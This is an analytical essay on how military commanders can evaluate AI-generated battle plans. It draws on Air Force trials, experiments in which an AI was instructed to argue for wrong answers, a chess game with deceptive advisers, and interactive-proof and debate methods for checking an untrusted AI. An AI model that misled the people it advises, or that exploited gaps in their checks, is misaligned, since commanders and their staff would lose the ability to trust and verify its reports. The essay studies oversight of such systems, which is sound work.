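The best-known evidence about AI plans, as opposed to AI arguments, comes from an American trial in September 2025. *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account by Henley, reports that six industry teams and one Air Force team tested planning tools with American, Canadian and British operators. The tools produced courses of action in under a minute, taking into account risk, fuel, time, routes and the mix of forces. The Air Force judged 97 per cent of the best tool's plans viable and tactically valid. Human planners took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans met that standard.

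The colonel in charge, John Ohlund, explained the limits of the comparison in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). Humans and machines received the same documents beforehand, about 20 pages, but the company behind the best tool had cleaned up every spreadsheet and converted the text into a form its software could use. The organisers deliberately put the human planners under stress and gave them problems outside their training, such as protecting a drifting Navy ship. One planner was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The planners all had to work with unclassified stand-ins for the data they normally used.

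A staff that had practised the kind of operation it was planning would probably do better than 48 per cent. But commanders in war also face unfamiliar problems under stress, so the human figure still has some relevance. The 97 per cent is harder to apply to the crossing, because nobody will have tidied the spreadsheets beforehand.

It is also the highest score among seven tools, and the highest of several scores tends to overstate a tool's quality. If every tool had a long-run average of 90 per cent viable plans and produced 30 plans, there would still be a 76 per cent chance that at least one scored 97 per cent or higher. The prepared data probably explain more of the result than luck does, but a headquarters that bought the winning tool should expect a somewhat lower score from it.

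Richards and Arrington explain that "viable" essentially means that a plan could work given constraints such as fuel and the make-up of the force. The first three rows of the table contain claims of this kind. A viable plan may still fail because the enemy does something unexpected, and two viable plans may differ greatly in their chances of success. If the northern and southern crossings are both viable, the rating does not help the commander choose between them.

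Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use, and producing courses of action is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for making a plan that units can carry out. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, described some of the outputs as "80% solutions" and a good starting point.

### Errors that nobody thinks to check

An earlier trial in the same series shows why staff may not check a claim even when they could. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), Major General Robert Claude said that AI tools produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while human staff took about 16 minutes to produce three. Some of the AI's plans would not have worked, and the errors were subtle. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* gives the example of an AI that proposed infrared-guided weapons without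 properly allowing for the weather.

Any officer can look up a weather forecast, but she first has to realise that the choice of weapon depends on the weather. If the AI left the weather out of its plan, every statement in the plan may still be true. She needs either enough expertise to notice the omission or a critic to point it out.

The number of plans is another obstacle to checking them. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. An officer who spent five minutes on each solution would need 25 hours to check those for one problem. The officer could check only the plan the commander intended to use, but a person or a computer would already have picked it from the 300. If a computer picks the plan with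 the highest score, it will tend to favour plans whose flaws don't lower their scores.

### Trust with and without feedback

Even when people eventually find out whether advice was right, they may not use that knowledge well. Jones and colleagues tested how an AI's record affects whether people follow it. In their first three experiments, participants answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with an AI that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. In all of the first four conversations, the AI argued for the right answer with some participants and the wrong answer with others. Some people learned the correct answer after each conversation, while others never did. In the fifth conversation, the AI always disagreed with the participant.

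The table shows how often people ended up agreeing with it in that last conversation.

| Last question | Feedback on earlier answers? | AI had been right four times | AI had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| One the participant was unsure about | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| One the participant was unsure about | No | 90% | 89% |
| One the participant was sure about, and right | Yes | 67% | 21% |
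| One the participant was sure about, and right | No | 38% | 48% |

People trusted a reliable AI more than an unreliable one when they received feedback. Without feedback, they followed both about equally often; the gap between 38 and 48 per cent was not statistically significant. Trust in the AI generally started high and fell only when people learned that it had been wrong.

On the questions in the lower half of the table, the AI always argued for a wrong answer, and participants had been 95 per cent sure, on average, of the right one. The 67 per cent are people whom the AI talked out of a correct answer, and a good record had made them easier to mislead.

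The participants had reason to give the AI's answers some weight, even when they felt sure of their own. The AI had just been right four times out of four, while people in the first experiment and elsewhere in the study were often sure and wrong. Of all answers given with at least 90 per cent confidence, 45 per cent were incorrect. The participants went wrong because the researchers had changed what the AI was doing, and they could not have detected the change from its record.

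The AI's record also affected people's trust in it more than their willingness to follow it. Participants who had seen the AI make four mistakes rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet 61 per cent of them followed it on a question they were unsure about. They could not tell whether the AI was making honest mistakes or had been instructed to mislead them. A commander would need to know which, because she can correct for a planner that underestimates fuel but should switch off one that an enemy has tampered with.

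A fourth experiment compared AI and human advisers and gave people feedback throughout. An AI with a perfect record persuaded people 90 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for one that had been right half the time. For human advisers the figures were 51 and 45 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Jones and colleagues suggest that the human advisers may have explained even their right answers badly. If officers respond in the same way, a run of good advice will raise the AI's standing more than the chief of staff's.

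The experiments also offer a little support for judging by argument. In the first and last conversations, where the AI's record could not distort the comparison, it persuaded people 81 per cent of the time when its answer was right and 71 per cent of the time when it was wrong. That is a likelihood ratio of 1.14, enough to raise a commander's confidence that the AI is right from 50 per cent to 53. Right answers had an advantage of about one percentage point among people who had been 50 per cent sure of their own answer and about 17 points among those who had been 90 per cent sure. People who rated themselves more expert in a subject were no harder to persuade about it, but people who enjoy thinking hard were harder to persuade.

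Most of the participants were students, nobody paid them for right answers, and conversations in the first experiment averaged little more than a minute. An officer with lives at stake would presumably take more care, but she would also usually get less feedback and wait much longer for it.

### Judging moves in a chess game

Someone who cannot identify the honest adviser may still choose well by looking at what each one recommends. *Deception Chess* describes a 2023 game in which a player called Alex played against a computer with help from three advisers, two of whom were secretly trying to make him lose. Alex knew that someone was deceiving him. He focused on whether each suggested move would improve his position, avoided risky moves, and gave weight to those that all three advisers supported.

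He won, and said afterwards that judging a move had been much easier than thinking of one. But he gave a 70 per cent chance that Aphyer, one of the deceivers, was the honest adviser. Aphyer had given mostly good advice so that he could betray the player later, but the computer's position collapsed before he got the chance. Aphyer thought another 15 moves would probably have been enough.

At move 21, the honest adviser wanted Alex to advance his queen. Aphyer, who was trying to deceive Alex, also thought this was the best move, so he invented a worry that the queen might get trapped. Alex believed him and played something else. Computer analysis later showed that the queen really could have been trapped, so Aphyer had saved Alex from a serious mistake. Anyone judging the advisers by the quality of their advice would have counted this as evidence that Aphyer was honest.

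The game illustrates how a commander might get a good plan from an adviser she has misjudged, but it is one game between amateurs, against a weak opponent, so it can't show how often the method works. Alex could also see every piece on the board and knew how each one moved. The commander can judge the bridge timetable that way, but not a forecast about a reserve she can't see.

### Questioning one AI

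*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* examines how much a person can learn by checking details that a single AI supplies. It borrows from a branch of computer science in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover that it doesn't trust. Its main example is a conference schedule that an AI says has no clashes. The organiser lists everything that must hold, such as each speaker being free at the right time, and picks one requirement at random. The AI supplies the relevant entries, and the organiser compares them with the original records. She rejects the schedule if a check fails and accepts it after enough checks pass.

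The random choice makes the method work however cleverly the AI argues. If there are J requirements and at least one is false, and the organiser carries out each check correctly with probability c, then

P(a faulty schedule passes one check) ≤ 1 − c/J

With 100 requirements and c at 90 per cent, a single check is very weak evidence. The organiser needs 332 passes in a row to bring the chance of accepting a faulty schedule down to 5 per cent. She would do better to go through the whole list twice, which takes 200 checks and, at the same level of care, would miss a lone fault only 1 per cent of the time. Random checks are more useful when faults are common. If ten of the 100 requirements were false, 32 passes would be enough.

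More checks also make it more likely that a sound plan will be rejected by mistake. If an officer wrongly failed one correct item in every hundred, a perfect schedule would pass all 332 checks only 4 per cent of the time.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) take a theoretical approach in *How to Avoid Debate*. They object that debate needs two equally able AIs, one of which is truthful, and look for methods that need only one AI. Their systems let an efficient verifier check a long computation that depends on many human judgments while asking for only a few of them. This is impossible in general, because a result that depends on every judgment being right cannot be confirmed without checking them all. In one of their two settings, they therefore require the result to be robust, meaning that it stays the same if a small fraction of the judgments are wrong.

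Suppose a plan would still work if up to 5 per cent of its 1,000 details were wrong. If more than 5 per cent are wrong, accurately checking 59 at random will find an error at least 95 per cent of the time. But if every lorry has to cross the same small bridge, one wrong detail about the bridge can ruin the plan, and 59 checks will probably miss it. Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks more robust through redundancy, for instance by asking several people the same question. The military equivalent would be a second bridge and spare lorries, which make a plan easier to verify as well as safer.

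Neither method can verify what the enemy will do. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* requires a claim with a definite truth value and a verifier who has a check with a known chance of exposing an error. No officer has such a check for the enemy commander's next decision. Nobody has tested the paper's method on people. The paper does report simulations in which one AI defended its answers and another questioned it freely, without the method's random checks. The table shows how often the questioner accepted the first AI's original answer unchanged. GPQA Diamond is a set of hard science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam is harder.

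| AI answering / AI questioning | Questions | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Likelihood ratio of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 / GPT-5.4-mini | GPQA Diamond | 54% | 4% | 12.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 / Haiku 4.5 | GPQA Diamond | 67% | 15% | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.5 / Gemini 3.1 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 73% | 37% | 2.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 / Haiku 4.5 | Humanity's Last Exam | 25% | 32% | 0.8 |

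With the same pair of Claude models, an answer that survived Haiku's questioning was much more likely to be right on the easier questions. On the harder ones, surviving was no evidence that the answer was right, perhaps because Haiku could no longer tell a good reply from a bad one. A commander's questions may similarly expose errors about bridges, where she knows what a good answer looks like, but miss them on subjects where she doesn't.

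### A record made in exercises

A commander sees few results in war by which to judge an adviser's record. An adviser that is right nine times in ten has about a 5 per cent chance of getting 29 decisions in a row right. To be reasonably sure that her adviser was better than that, she would need to see at least 29 successes without a failure, which is more opposed river crossings than any general will command.

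The commander can collect evidence faster by recording the smaller forecasts inside each plan, such as march times and fuel use. One exercise might produce dozens, but they are not all independent, since a single mistake about mud could make every march time wrong. They are also mostly about her own forces, so predicting fuel use to within 2 per cent would not show that the AI can predict what an enemy general will do.

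Wargames could simulate the enemy's response, but the results depend on what their designers assumed. Suppose the enemy reserve is 240 kilometres away and the corps needs 24 hours to cross and dig in. If the game moves the reserve at 8 kilometres an hour, the reserve will arrive after 30 hours in every run, as the AI predicted, and the northern plan will look safe. But no run tests the figure of 8 kilometres an hour, which the AI may have taken from the same manual as the game's designers.

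The staff can get more from the game by changing the assumption until the plan fails. Here it fails if the reserve moves faster than 10 kilometres an hour. The commander then knows which fact matters most and can ask her intelligence officers how fast that division moved in the past. She could also have an experienced officer play the enemy and make moves the game would not usually generate. Even in the Nellis trial, operators had to add bad weather by hand because the simulation lacked it.

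An AI's record in ordinary cases may also be a poor guide to its performance in the case that decides the campaign. Suppose an AI gives good advice in 95 per cent of routine situations and 60 per cent of surprising ones, and that 98 per cent of exercises are routine. Its overall record will be 94 per cent. An enemy will try to surprise the commander, and if it succeeds, she will get good advice only 60 per cent of the time. She should keep a separate record for exercises in which the enemy did something nobody had planned for, although that record will be short.

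### Officers who stop checking

All of these checks need officers who are willing and able to carry them out. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, argue that AI advice will erode both qualities. They believe automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when it is demonstrably wrong, will make officers less willing to check. They also believe repeated deference stops commanders from developing *coup d'œil*, the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz's term for seeing quickly what matters in a confused situation, because officers acquire it by making judgments themselves.

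They cite research in which people accepted automated recommendations 60 to 80 per cent of the time, even wrong ones. But the rate varies too much for a single figure to describe the problem. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, the share of people who adopted a wrong answer in the last conversation ranged from 21 per cent, when they were sure of their own answer and knew the AI had been wrong before, to 96 per cent, when they were unsure and it had been right. The argument about *coup d'œil* is plausible but rests on Clausewitz's account of how commanders learn, not on a study of officers who have worked with AI for years.

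The Nellis trial could support either side. Henley reports that operators began sceptical and came to trust the tools more as they used them. That was reasonable if they were learning that the plans worked. But it isn't clear from the accounts of the trial whether operators found out which plans the evaluators had rejected, and in the experiments without feedback, people trusted bad advice as readily as good. Nguyen, at least, noticed that some of the plans were imperfect.

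Brittain-Hale and Soldaat want military academies to make officers record the reasoning behind their decisions, practise challenging recommendations and keep the ability to work without AI. Staff cuts could undo such training. Richards and Arrington think AI should shrink the part of a headquarters that produces information, but they warn that removing too much human expertise would make the headquarters less able to withstand the shocks of combat. It would also leave fewer people who might notice that a plan had ignored the weather. They propose that the Pentagon first test a smaller staff in one headquarters. The trial should compare how many errors the smaller staff and a full-sized staff each catch in the same AI plans.
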